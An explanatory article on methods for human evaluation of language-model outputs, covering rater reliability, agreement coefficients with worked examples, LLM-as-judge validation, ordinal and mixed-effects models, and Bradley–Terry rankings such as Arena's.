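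Those models are now far out of date, and some readers have had years of practice. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to identify the source of 300 articles, some written by GPT-4o and other models of that period. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. These were skilled readers judging whole articles, so the result does not show that the average person can do this, but hiding the author's name from such readers may achieve very little.

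Neither study measured whether suspecting AI changes a quality score. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of the raters that a text came from a person and the other half that the same text came from a machine. Asking raters to guess the source afterwards gives weaker evidence, since a rater may guess "AI" because the text is bad.

Reports should say what raters were told about the source. Cooper and Yamagishi told their listeners that every voice was synthetic, although five of the top 11 "systems" were human speakers.

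### Raters who are wrong

Raters are sometimes confident and consistent but wrong. The usual solution is to choose experts, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar cite one study in which using experts changed the results for machine translation and another in which it made no difference for generated poems. This difference is plausible because raters need expertise to spot a subtle mistranslation but may not need it to enjoy a poem.

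Raters' claims of expertise do not guarantee accurate judgements. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to work out whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 80.8% for local students, although the sample was too small for the difference to be significant. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from about $41 to $93, compared with about $69 for the students.

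Experts make mistakes too, and strong AI systems can now expose them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems' final answers to 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics with solutions written by the specialists who contributed the problems. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several problems wrong, but when the specialists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors. After they corrected these, Astra's answers proved right, bringing its final score to 49 out of 50.

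Errors in the official answers lower the best systems' scores the most. If five of 50 official answers were wrong and nobody noticed, a system that had correctly solved 49 problems would probably score about 44, while one that had solved 21 would lose only about two points. The gap between them would look smaller than it is.

Researchers should ask experts to re-examine disagreements before counting them as errors, ideally without knowing whether an answer came from a person or a machine. They should also recheck a random sample of answers marked correct, because rechecking only a system's apparent mistakes can raise its score but never lower it. Wrong answers are less likely to be marked correct in *TheoPhysEval*, where the answers are hard to guess and two people are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number. The risk is greater for questions such as "Is this summary accurate?", which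 a careless expert and a bad system can easily both get wrong. Reports should state how many expert judgements changed and why.

### Raters who secretly use language models

If a rater pastes the task into a chatbot, researchers pay human rates for an LLM's judgement. If ten raters use the same chatbot, their agreement may look reassuring, but their ratings are closer to one judge's opinion than to ten independent ones.

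Estimates of the problem vary because they measure different things:

- **People who get help:** Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users, nearly a third of whom said they had used language models in some of their survey work.
- **Researchers who notice it:** Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from a language model.
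- **Software that completes the whole survey:** Phelim Bradley, the chief executive of Prolific, says his company's research found such agents in 1% of cases or fewer on every type of platform except MTurk. For MTurk, the blog post *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026) gives a figure of about 16%.

Prolific's low figure is consistent with the survey of its users, because a person who asks a chatbot for help is not an automated agent. But Prolific has an interest in the result. The political scientist Sean Westwood objects in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that outsiders cannot verify the figure because the company has not given them access to its detection tool.

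These estimates come from surveys, often with written answers, so they are a poor guide to how many people use a chatbot to choose a number from 1 to 5. A numeric rating has no writing style to examine, but researchers can still look for very fast responses, or for ratings that match a popular chatbot's much more closely than other raters' do. Asking raters for a short written explanation provides text to examine, but also gives them an incentive to use a chatbot.

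Velutharambath and colleagues found that researchers often try to stop participants from using language models by warning them against it or by blocking copying and pasting. These measures reduce such use but don't eliminate it, and a warning may even give some participants the idea. Researchers should report which tools raters were allowed to use, how they checked that raters complied, and how many people they excluded.

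### Blinding, random order and counterbalancing

Researchers have three standard protections against bias, and each covers only part of the problem:

| Protection | What researchers do | What it reduces | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding | Hide which system or person produced each output | Favouritism based on a known name | Preferences for length, confidence or a familiar style, and correct guesses about the source |
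| Random order | Draw a new order of outputs for each rater | Consistent advantages from position, fatigue or the previous output | Range-equalising bias, because raters still hear or read the same set |
| Counterbalancing | Put each system in each position equally often | Position effects that random order might leave by chance in a small study | Range-equalising bias and every preference about the content |

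None of them helps if most raters miss the same factual error. They also do nothing about secret chatbot use.

In pairwise comparisons, counterbalancing can stop position bias from favouring one system. Suppose two systems are equally good, but 10% of raters always choose the output on the left. If system X is always on the left, it wins 55% of comparisons. If it is on the left half the time, it wins 50%, which is correct. Even with counterbalancing, these raters make real differences look smaller, so a system that should win 60% of comparisons would win 59%.

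With three systems, researchers can use the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Each system then appears once in each position, but B directly follows A in two of the three orders and never directly follows C. If A is terrible, B will benefit from the contrast more often than C does. Using all six possible orders equally often fixes this.

Hämäläinen and Alnajjar would also accept a fixed order, because it at least affects every rater in the same way. That is reasonable for comparing raters but risky for comparing systems. If the same system always follows the worst one, every rater will tend to rate it too highly, and recruiting more raters will not remove the bias.

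## What does disagreement between raters mean?

A bias that every rater shares leaves no trace in their ratings, because they still agree with one another. Disagreement is easy to see but harder to interpret. Suppose five people read a chatbot's advice on fasting and say whether it is harmful. Two say yes and three say no. The split has at least four possible causes:

| Cause | Why two raters said yes | How researchers can recognise it |
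|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | They clicked without reading the advice. | They also get obvious cases wrong, and change their answers when they see the same advice again. |
| An unclear question | They counted advice that could hurt someone with diabetes. The others had a healthy reader in mind. | Raters' explanations reveal different definitions, and a clearer question narrows the split. |
| An output that is hard to judge | They suspected that the fast was dangerously long but did not know. | Raters say they are unsure, and agree more once they have time or medical information. |
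| Different values | They think a chatbot should never give such advice. The others think adults can decide for themselves. | Raters agree on the question and the facts, repeat their answers later and still disagree. |

When raters split 3–2 on an output, carelessness is the only possible cause that is their fault. The split looks the same whatever the cause, so researchers need other evidence to identify why the raters disagreed, such as repeated outputs, obvious test cases and written explanations.

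Even simple questions can be unclear. Elangovan and colleagues give the example "Is there a dog in this image?", which may leave raters unsure whether a toy dog or a wolf counts. They describe a remedy in which workers first look for ambiguous cases, and researchers then add some of these, with answers, to the instructions before the main raters start.

Raters may also disagree because they imagine different uses for their answers. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. They were less willing to say that an outfit broke the dress code than to say that it had the features the code banned.

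### Three measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of outputs to which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but raters who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To find *p*ₑ, researchers calculate the share of items to which each rater gave a particular answer, multiply the two shares, and add up the products for all possible answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

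Suppose two raters say whether each of 100 summaries is safe to publish:

| | Rater 2: yes | Rater 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: yes** | 90 | 5 |
| **Rater 1: no** | 5 | 0 |

The two raters agree on 90 of the 100 summaries, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. Each says yes 95 times, so *p*ₑ is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

Both figures are correct. The raters agree 90% of the time because they nearly always say yes. But each flagged five summaries as unsafe, and they never flagged the same one, which should worry a publisher hoping to catch unsafe summaries. If they had both said yes to 45 summaries and both said no to another 45, percent agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

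Percent agreement is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know how often raters gave each answer. In *Deep-Reporter*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2026) had two experts check 500 records of AI agents at work and reported their agreement as 89.5%. If that is simple percent agreement, kappa would be about 0.79 if each expert accepted half the records, but about 0.42 if each accepted 90%. The higher kappa is more likely, because the team's automated filter kept about 8,000 of 17,000 records, which is close to half.

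The name "kappa" is also too imprecise. Randolph's kappa assumes that raters who guess pick every answer equally often. For the 100 summaries, *p*ₑ would then be 0.5 and kappa 0.80, so two papers could report −0.05 and 0.80 for the same ratings.

In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) discuss which assumption suits which study. In one set of 52 comparisons, people preferred GPT-3.5's answer to that of a weaker model, Alpaca-13B, 79% of the time. On average, 81% of raters sided with the majority, but a coefficient that estimates chance agreement from the observed answers was only 0.24. They consider Randolph's version a better fit when one system wins overwhelmingly, because disagreement about the rare exceptions hardly affects the conclusion. That is reasonable for choosing a winner but would be a poor way to check whether raters can spot rare dangerous outputs.

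The 0.24 is a value of Krippendorff's alpha, which compares disagreements instead of agreements:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same output. *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the study, whichever outputs they belong to. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some outputs have more ratings than others. It can also count a small disagreement as less serious than a large one. Suppose two raters score five outputs:

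| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The raters give the same score only once, but never differ by more than a point. If any difference counts as a full disagreement, *D*ₒ is 0.80, *D*ₑ is 0.89 and alpha is 0.10. If researchers use squared distances, *D*ₒ is still 0.80, but *D*ₑ rises to 4.44 and alpha to 0.82. The version for ordinal data, which bases distance on how many ratings lie between two scores, also gives 0.82 here. If a report gives alpha without naming the version, readers have to guess which one the researchers used.

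### Agreeing on the wrong answer

No agreement coefficient can detect a mistake that all the raters make. Suppose 40 of 100 summaries contain obvious errors, 20 contain an invented statistic that looks plausible, and 40 are accurate. Two raters who don't check the statistics will reject the first 40 and accept the other 60. Their kappa is 1, the maximum, even though both wrongly accepted 20 summaries.

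Adding raters does not solve this. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports safety ratings from more than 100 people in the United States, who all judged the same 350 chatbot conversations, in which people had tried to provoke bad answers. A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of conversations. In 30%, the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse was true.

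Random errors would be unlikely to produce such a one-sided result with so many raters. The crowd may have missed real dangers, or the experts, who also define the guidelines for raters, may have a stricter idea of safety than most people. The size of the gap does not show which explanation is right, but adding another hundred raters from the same pool would probably not have closed it.

### Should researchers aim for high agreement?

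Many researchers treat agreement as a test of quality. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between about 0.67 and 0.80. The case for a threshold is strong when a question has a correct answer. If trained raters cannot agree whether a summary contains a claim that is missing from the article, another team would probably get different results. On crowdsourcing sites, where spam is common, low agreement can also be an early sign that people are not reading the outputs.

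An agreement threshold gives researchers a reason to raise agreement in ways that do not improve the ratings, such as choosing easy outputs, dropping raters who disagree, or training raters to share the researchers' opinion.

The opposing view, often called perspectivism, is that disagreement is information. Fleisig and colleagues argue that researchers confuse two meanings of "bias". A rater whose answers are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but this doesn't make them prejudiced or wrong. A member of the community targeted by an insult may recognise it when most raters do not. Raters also disagree on tasks that seem factual. When labelling images, for example, they may differ over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird.

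Perspectivism makes careless answers harder to remove, as Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge, because any disagreement might be a sincere opinion. Researchers can catch carelessness without penalising unusual views by including test cases with obvious answers and by showing raters the same output more than once.

The two positions conflict less once researchers decide what they are asking raters to do. Fleisig and colleagues describe a distinction between prescriptive tasks, in which raters apply strict rules, and descriptive tasks, in which they give their own opinions. High agreement is a fair target for a prescriptive question such as "Does this translation leave out a sentence?". For a descriptive question such as "Is this poem moving?", a low alpha may mean that people have different tastes, and forcing it up would make the results reflect readers' opinions less accurately.

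Many tasks mix the two, with limits on which opinions count as reasonable. Raters can reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". People dispute the limits for labels such as "harmful" or "offensive". Researchers should state the limits before collecting ratings, because otherwise the majority of whoever takes part will set them.

### Do groups of raters differ?

*DICES*, a dataset of safety ratings, was designed to answer what disagreement between raters means. Most studies use three to five raters per conversation, but in the smaller part of DICES, 123 people each rated all 350 conversations. The larger part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from 173 people in India and the United States. The dataset contains over 2.5 million answers in total and records each rater's gender and other characteristics.

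For the smaller part, Aroyo and colleagues measured how far members of each ethnic group agreed among themselves. Latine raters agreed significantly more than the other groups on a measure of inter-rater reliability. But White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, when agreement was measured as the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. Which group seemed most united therefore depended on the measure. Both measures describe agreement within a group, and two groups can each agree internally while holding opposite views.

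These results exclude 19 of the 123 raters, whose work the researchers judged to be poor. Some had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. The exclusions removed 6 of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latine raters. With such small groups, this difference could be due to chance, but researchers who compare groups should report exclusions for each group.

Other evidence on demographics is mixed. Aroyo and colleagues cite a study in which toxicity ratings from raters who identified as African American or LGBTQ differed significantly from those of raters who identified as neither. Fleisig and colleagues cite one study that found no significant gender differences across several language tasks, and another in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation individually did little to predict disagreement about hate speech. In a third, race helped predict ratings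 of hate speech, while gender and education did not. Raters' social media use and their opinions about toxic content online also helped considerably.

A standard list of demographic questions is therefore not enough. Researchers evaluating a content filter should probably also ask raters whether they have experienced online abuse, and those evaluating a poetry generator might ask how often they read poems.

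A study can include people from many backgrounds and still have too few from each to show how their views differ. The smaller part of *DICES* has only 13 multiracial raters after exclusions, or about two for each combination of gender and age group. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) modelled how combinations of rater characteristics relate to safety ratings. For some rare combinations, the estimated effect was about equally likely to be positive or negative.

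### What majority vote and averaging remove

Researchers usually reduce several ratings of an output to one. Only about 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read describe how they resolved disagreements. Majority vote was the most common method, at 38%, followed by averaging (24%) and consensus (17%).

Majority voting works well when there is a correct answer and raters make independent mistakes. If three raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Majority voting does not help when raters make the same mistake, and it can remove a minority's opinion completely.

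Suppose 80 raters from the general public and 20 from a religious minority judge 50 jokes about that minority's religion. For every joke, 8 of the 80 and 18 of the 20 find it offensive. The majority vote labels all 50 jokes inoffensive, so 0% would be reported as offensive. The average shows that 26% of raters objected, but not that the minority objected much more often. Reporting the rate for each group, 10% and 90%, would be more useful than reporting the majority vote or the average.

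How much weight the minority's view should get depends on the decision. If the jokes are for a religious charity's newsletter, the 90% matters most. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from "democratic" tasks, in which everyone's view counts equally, to "expert-driven" ones, and they count lived experience as a kind of expertise. Majority vote is one choice within that range, and researchers should justify it as they would any other.

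Discussing ratings until everyone agrees can correct a misreading, because one rater can point to the sentence that another missed. But the most confident rater may also persuade the others of something false, and the final ratings will show perfect agreement either way. Researchers should keep the ratings from before the discussion and calculate agreement from those.

### LLM judges and uncertain raters

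Disagreement between people can make an LLM judge look better than it is. Elangovan and colleagues tested this with a dataset called MNLI, in which people had decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of about 10,000 items had labels from five people. The researchers ran Claude 3 Sonnet 20 times on each item and compared its most common answer with the human majority. These are the values of Krippendorff's alpha:

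| Human labels | Share of items | Between humans | Human majority and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Across all items, the judge seems to agree with people slightly better than people agree with each other. But it does worse on items where all five people gave the same answer.

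The comparison exaggerates the gap, because selecting only unanimous items guarantees the 1.00. A sixth person would be a fairer benchmark, since they would probably also disagree with some of those answers. The more useful finding is that the judge contradicted all five people on 11% of the unanimous items, or roughly 600 sentences that people apparently found clear, and these errors aren't visible in the overall alpha of 0.72.

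Elangovan and colleagues also show that a judge answering at random can look competitive when a dataset has many items on which raters disagree. If two people give opposite answers to a yes/no question, a coin toss will always match one of them. Over many such questions, coin tosses agree with each person about half the time, while the two people never agree with each other.

Readers can also learn little from the size of a coefficient about the kind of mistake a judge makes. When another judge, Mistral Large v2, scored the coherence of news summaries from 1 to 5, its alpha with the human median was 0.49. It gave no summary a 1 and almost none a 5, although the human median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. A developer looking for the best summaries would get little help from this judge, but would have to look at the distribution of scores as well as alpha to see that.

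These models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current judges, but researchers can still group outputs by how far people agreed and report the judge's results for each group. For matters of opinion, Elangovan and colleagues suggest grouping outputs by their median human rating and comparing the distributions of human and machine ratings within each group. They use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. This measure doesn't require a single correct rating, but it can miss a few outputs that people rate 1 and the judge rates 4.

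Researchers should also run an LLM judge more than once. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) examines judges whose ratings change between runs. However, consistency does not prove quality. For coherence ratings, Claude 3 Sonnet's alpha was 0.83 between its own runs but 0.24 with the human median.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

Most rating tasks force people to choose one answer, even if they think two are reasonable. For example, a reply might be toxic if read literally but harmless if read as a joke. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this forced choice affects comparisons between LLM judges and people.

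Suppose 40% of raters think only "toxic" is a reasonable label for a reply, 30% think only "not toxic" is, and 30% think both are. If raters must choose one label and those in the last group choose at random, 55% will answer "toxic". The result would be the same if nobody saw two reasonable answers and 55% thought the reply was toxic. In general, researchers cannot work out from forced choices how many people saw more than one reasonable answer.

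Suppose an LLM judge has the same mix of assessments across repeated runs as the human raters, but always picks "not toxic" when both answers seem reasonable. It will answer "toxic" only 40% of the time. A standard comparison counts this as an error because most raters answer "toxic" and most of the judge's runs answer "not toxic", even though the judge and the raters assess the reply in the same way.

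Guerdan and colleagues propose asking each rater for a "response set", meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable. In the example, 70% of response sets would include "toxic". A company that wants to block anything arguably toxic can use that figure, while another can block only content that no rater would consider non-toxic.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. In an earlier version of their paper, which tested eight models, Mistral Small ranked first as a judge of toxicity with response sets but seventh under forced choice.

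The human response sets in these tests were simulated. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers assumed a probability that someone who had picked one answer would also have accepted the other, and varied it over a range estimated from the LLM judges. When this probability was low, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well as response sets. The gap became substantial only when the probability reached about 20% to 30%. The experiments show that relying on forced choice can lead to choosing the wrong judge, but not how often this happens with real people.

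The easiest remedy is to add a "maybe" option, with instructions to use it when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, or a "tie" option for comparisons. Researchers who already have forced choices can collect both kinds of answer for a small sample. In the tests, 100 outputs with both kinds were enough to choose judges almost as well as with full response sets. Selecting several answers may take raters more effort, so a pilot should check that they understand the task.

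### Reporting agreement

A report should name the coefficient and its version, such as "Krippendorff's alpha for ordinal data", and give the number of raters and the number of outputs they judged in common. It should also give percent agreement and how often raters used each answer. For two raters and a yes/no question, it is even better to give the four numbers in a table like the one for the 100 summaries, because readers can calculate any coefficient from them.

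Each criterion needs its own agreement figure, because raters may agree closely about grammar but hardly at all about humour, and averaging the two figures would hide that difference.

The number of shared outputs matters because researchers often calculate agreement on a small sample. Mei and colleagues calculated theirs on five papers, though each required 31 answers. They also offer a template paragraph for other researchers, but its figures differ from those in their methods section. For yes/no questions, the template gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54, while the methods section gives 81% and 0.51. Publishing the individual ratings would let readers check which figures are right.

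Researchers should also say how they resolved disagreements, how many outputs this affected, and whether the system ranking changes under another reasonable method. If they removed any raters, they should say whether disagreeing with others was one of the reasons.

The most useful data researchers can publish are the individual ratings, with a code number for each rater. Readers can then recalculate agreement, compare groups or test an LLM judge on only the clear cases. Privacy limits which details about the raters can be included. In a pool of 20 colleagues, a rater's age, gender and ethnicity may be enough to identify them, and their opinions on political or religious outputs would then be public. Researchers can use broader categories, publish demographic totals separately from the ratings, or share the linked data only with people who agree to protect it. They need to decide what to share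 before recruiting, because raters can consent only to what they have been told.

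## How should ratings be analysed, and how many are needed?

Suppose systems A and B each answer the same 100 prompts, and three raters score all 200 outputs. The first rater scores A's outputs 0.6 points higher on average than B's, the second 0.3 points higher and the third 0.1 points lower, so A's mean score is about 0.27 points higher.

Only three people gave the 300 pairs of ratings, and one of them prefers B. A common mistake is to analyse the pairs as 300 independent pieces of evidence. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, this gives a 95% confidence interval for A's lead of about 0.14 to 0.39, which looks like a clear win. An interval based on the three raters' averages runs from about −0.6 to 1.1. The study is reasonable evidence of these three people's opinions but very weak evidence of anyone else's.

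*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this mistake. The researchers simulated experiments by drawing from real ratings, including a large set in which people judged the toxicity of social media comments in batches of 20. Each experiment compared two simulated models with the human raters. The first model answered as people did, and the researchers changed some of the second model's answers at random, so a sound test should favour the first. They calculated p-values with and without keeping each batch's raters together. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the systems were equal.) When they changed 30% of the second model's answers, they needed two to five times as many toxicity ratings for a significant result if they kept raters together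 than if they did not, depending on how they scored the models.

### Separating the system from the rater

A mixed-effects model avoids this mistake by splitting each rating into parts. In this invented example, a strict rater gives a 4 to system A's output for a difficult prompt:

| Part | What it represents | Value |
|---|---|---|
| μ | The average rating in the study | 3.4 |
| βₛ | How much better the system is than average | +0.2 |
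| rⱼ | The rater's severity | −0.5 |
| dᵢ | The prompt's difficulty, which affects every system's output | −0.3 |
| aₛⱼ | This rater's particular liking for this system | +0.1 |
| bₛᵢ | How well this system handled this prompt, compared with its usual standard | +0.4 |
| εₛᵢⱼ | Everything else, such as a passing mood | +0.7 |
| **Rating** | | **4.0** |

In symbols, the rating that rater *j* gives to system *s* for prompt *i* is

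yₛᵢⱼ = μ + βₛ + rⱼ + dᵢ + aₛⱼ + bₛᵢ + εₛᵢⱼ.

Researchers mainly want to estimate βₛ, the system effect. They treat it as fixed because they care about these particular systems. They treat the rater and prompt parts as random, meaning the raters and prompts are samples from larger groups, and estimate how much each part typically varies. The more raters differ in which system they prefer, the wider the confidence interval for the difference between systems.

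Raters can differ widely in severity without distorting comparisons if every rater scores every item. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of AI and creative decisions in teams, four raters each scored all 148 submissions. The strictest rater's average was 3.05 and the most lenient's was 5.36, but these differences cancelled out when teams were compared.

Differences in how much raters prefer one group of submissions to another don't cancel out in the same way. All four raters in that study scored one group above the other, but the standardised difference ranged from 0.24 to 0.72 across raters. Four other raters could have produced a noticeably larger or smaller average difference.

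Some researchers include severity in their model but leave out raters' liking for particular systems. Modelling severity alone would hardly widen the misleading interval for the three raters who compared A and B, because each of them scored both systems and severity had already cancelled out. Readers can often spot the omission in the model formula, which many papers print in the notation of the statistical language R. A model with `(1 | rater)` accounts only for severity, whereas `(system | rater)` also accounts for liking.

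### Modelling ratings as ordered answers

This model can predict a rating of 3.7, which no rater can give on a whole-number scale, and it assumes equal distances between the points. An ordinal mixed-effects model uses the same system, rater and prompt parts, but applies them to the opinion behind the rating. Write η for the sum of those parts. The rater's opinion is η plus a random amount drawn from a standard bell curve, and a set of cut-offs, written τ, turns that opinion into a rating. The probability of rating *i* is

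P(Y = i) = Φ(τᵢ − η) − Φ(τᵢ₋₁ − η),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The lowest rating has no cut-off below it and the highest has none above it. Statisticians call this an ordered probit model.

Suppose the four cut-offs on a five-point scale are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. If η is 0, a rater gives a 5 only when the random amount is above 1.5, which happens about 7% of the time. If a better system raises η to 0.5, the random amount only has to be above 1.0, which happens about 16% of the time:

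| Rating | η = 0 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 24.2% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 38.3% | 34.1% |
| 4 | 24.2% | 34.1% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 15.9% |

The mean rating rises from 3.00 to 3.48. If η instead rises from 1.5 to 2.0, opinion improves by the same amount, but the mean rises by only 0.30, from 4.32 to 4.62, because many raters were already giving 5s. A linear model treats the second improvement as smaller, while an ordinal model treats the two as equal.

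The software finds the cut-offs from the ratings, and Syiem and Velloso explain roughly how. If 10% of ratings are 1s, the first cut-off is −1.28, because 10% of a standard bell curve lies below that point. If another 15% are 2s, the second is −0.67, because 25% of the curve lies below it. In practice, the software estimates the cut-offs and the system effects together.

In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) tested how much it matters whether ratings are analysed with a linear or an ordinal mixed-effects model. They fitted ordinal models to six sets of human ratings of generated text to estimate how much raters and outputs typically vary, then used these estimates to simulate studies comparing two systems. The studies had 3 or 10 ratings per output and 50, 100 or 500 outputs per system, and each simulated rater saw 25 outputs. The true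 difference between the systems ranged from a quarter of the average distance between neighbouring cut-offs to the whole distance. For every combination of these settings, they simulated 100 studies and counted how often each model found a significant difference.

The ordinal model was more likely than the linear model to detect the difference in every setting. With 50 outputs, it did about as well as the linear model with 100. Its advantage was largest when ratings varied a lot and the true difference was small, which is common when people rate generated text.

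The test favoured the ordinal model, however, because Howcroft and Rieser had used one to generate the ratings, and real ratings may not fit such a model as well. With only 100 simulated studies per setting, each estimate of power could also be off by up to about 10 percentage points. The simulation is good evidence that an ordinal model can save effort, but researchers shouldn't count on needing half as many outputs.

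Syiem and Velloso recommend ordinal regression partly because it usually detects more than rank-based tests. In their sample of 94 CHI papers, they found only ten uses of it, compared with 84 t-tests and 71 analyses of variance, which test for differences among several means. The papers did not name the test for another 39 comparisons. Some researchers also switched assumptions partway through an analysis, using a rank-based test for an overall difference and then a test that subtracts ratings to find which conditions differed.

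In one of their worked examples, thirty people rated how physically demanding a home workout was with three ways of adjusting the height of a screen. People's typical ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.37 on the scale of underlying opinions, while the difference between manual and automatic adjustment was only 0.76. This difference was still significant in the model because each person had tried all three versions, so the versions could be compared within each person's own ratings.

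Another example is less convincing. In a virtual reality study, 102 people learned to assemble a puzzle in one of four ways and answered nine questions about how hard they had found it. The original analysis of variance found no significant differences. Syiem and Velloso's ordinal regressions found two, for physical demand (p = 0.019) and stress (p = 0.037). But they had made 27 comparisons, testing three groups against the fourth on each of the nine questions. Even if the four ways of learning were equally hard, one or two comparisons would probably look significant by chance.

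### Where these models struggle

Three raters are too few to estimate how much raters in general differ. The software may fail to converge, meaning it can't find a best estimate. It may also estimate that raters don't differ at all, which is worse because researchers can mistake this for a real finding. Researchers with only a few raters should report the difference between the systems for each rater and limit their conclusions to those people.

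Ordinal models can also fail to converge when a scale has many points. A 0-to-100 scale, as in a MUSHRA listening test, would need up to 100 cut-offs, most with very few ratings near them. Syiem and Velloso suggest instead using rank-based tests or beta regression, which suits continuous scores between two limits.

The standard ordinal model assumes that a better system shifts all opinions up by the same amount. That assumption fails when a system receives both more 1s and more 5s than its rival, since a single shift can't increase both. Researchers can let the spread of opinions differ between systems, but they should still compare the predicted share of each rating with the actual share, because a model can fit the mean well and still get these shares wrong.

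The results are also harder to read than means. Many papers use a logit version of the model, which gives odds ratios. In the puzzle study, the odds of a higher rating for physical demand were 0.30 times as large in one group as in another. Syiem and Velloso describe this as "70% less likely", but odds are not probabilities. If half of the second group gave a rating above some point on the scale, their odds would be 1 to 1. The first group's odds would then be 0.30 to 1, a probability of about 23%, which is 54% lower than 50%, not 70%. Researchers can avoid this confusion by publishing the share of raters that the model predicts would give each rating.

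### Ranking systems from pairwise comparisons

For pairwise comparisons, the usual method is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system a strength, θ, and calculates the probability that X beats Y from the difference between their strengths:

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_X − θ_Y)).

Suppose X beats Y in 75% of comparisons (odds of 3 to 1) and Y beats Z in 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1). The model multiplies the odds and predicts that X would beat Z 82% of the time (odds of 4.5 to 1), even if nobody has compared them. It also allows for the strength of opponents, so a system can't top the ranking just by facing weak ones. The prediction can fail if people judge different pairs by different qualities, for instance if they prefer X to Y for accuracy but Z to X for humour.

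The best-known public use of the model is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's open-source ranking software, includes an example with public votes on models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with a score of 1124 (95% confidence interval 1118 to 1131), and an earlier preview of the same model came second with 1098 (1082 to 1114). If the scores follow the usual chess scale, this 26-point lead means the newer version would win about 54% of their comparisons.

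A single rank doesn't show this uncertainty, so Arena now also publishes the range of ranks that each model could have. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one more than the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower limit of its own. Among the ten models in the example, the preview could rank from second to sixth.

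These intervals allow for chance in the votes, but researchers should also check for people who vote many times. Arena's *FAQ* invites visitors to cast as many votes as they like. A hundred votes from one person who loves bullet points are weaker evidence of what people generally prefer than one vote each from a hundred people.

### Adjusting for length and style

Voters often prefer longer answers, so a model can gain votes by writing more. In August 2024, LMSYS, which ran Arena at the time, published a ranking that adjusted for length and formatting. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain the method in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They fit the Bradley–Terry model as a logistic regression, which predicts a win from the difference between two models' strengths. The regression also includes terms for differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings,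 lists and bold passages.

The regression uses the difference in length between two answers as a share of their combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) differ by 20/1,020, or about 0.02. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or about 0.33. Because answer lengths vary from one comparison to the next, the regression can estimate how much voters favour longer answers separately from how strong each model is.

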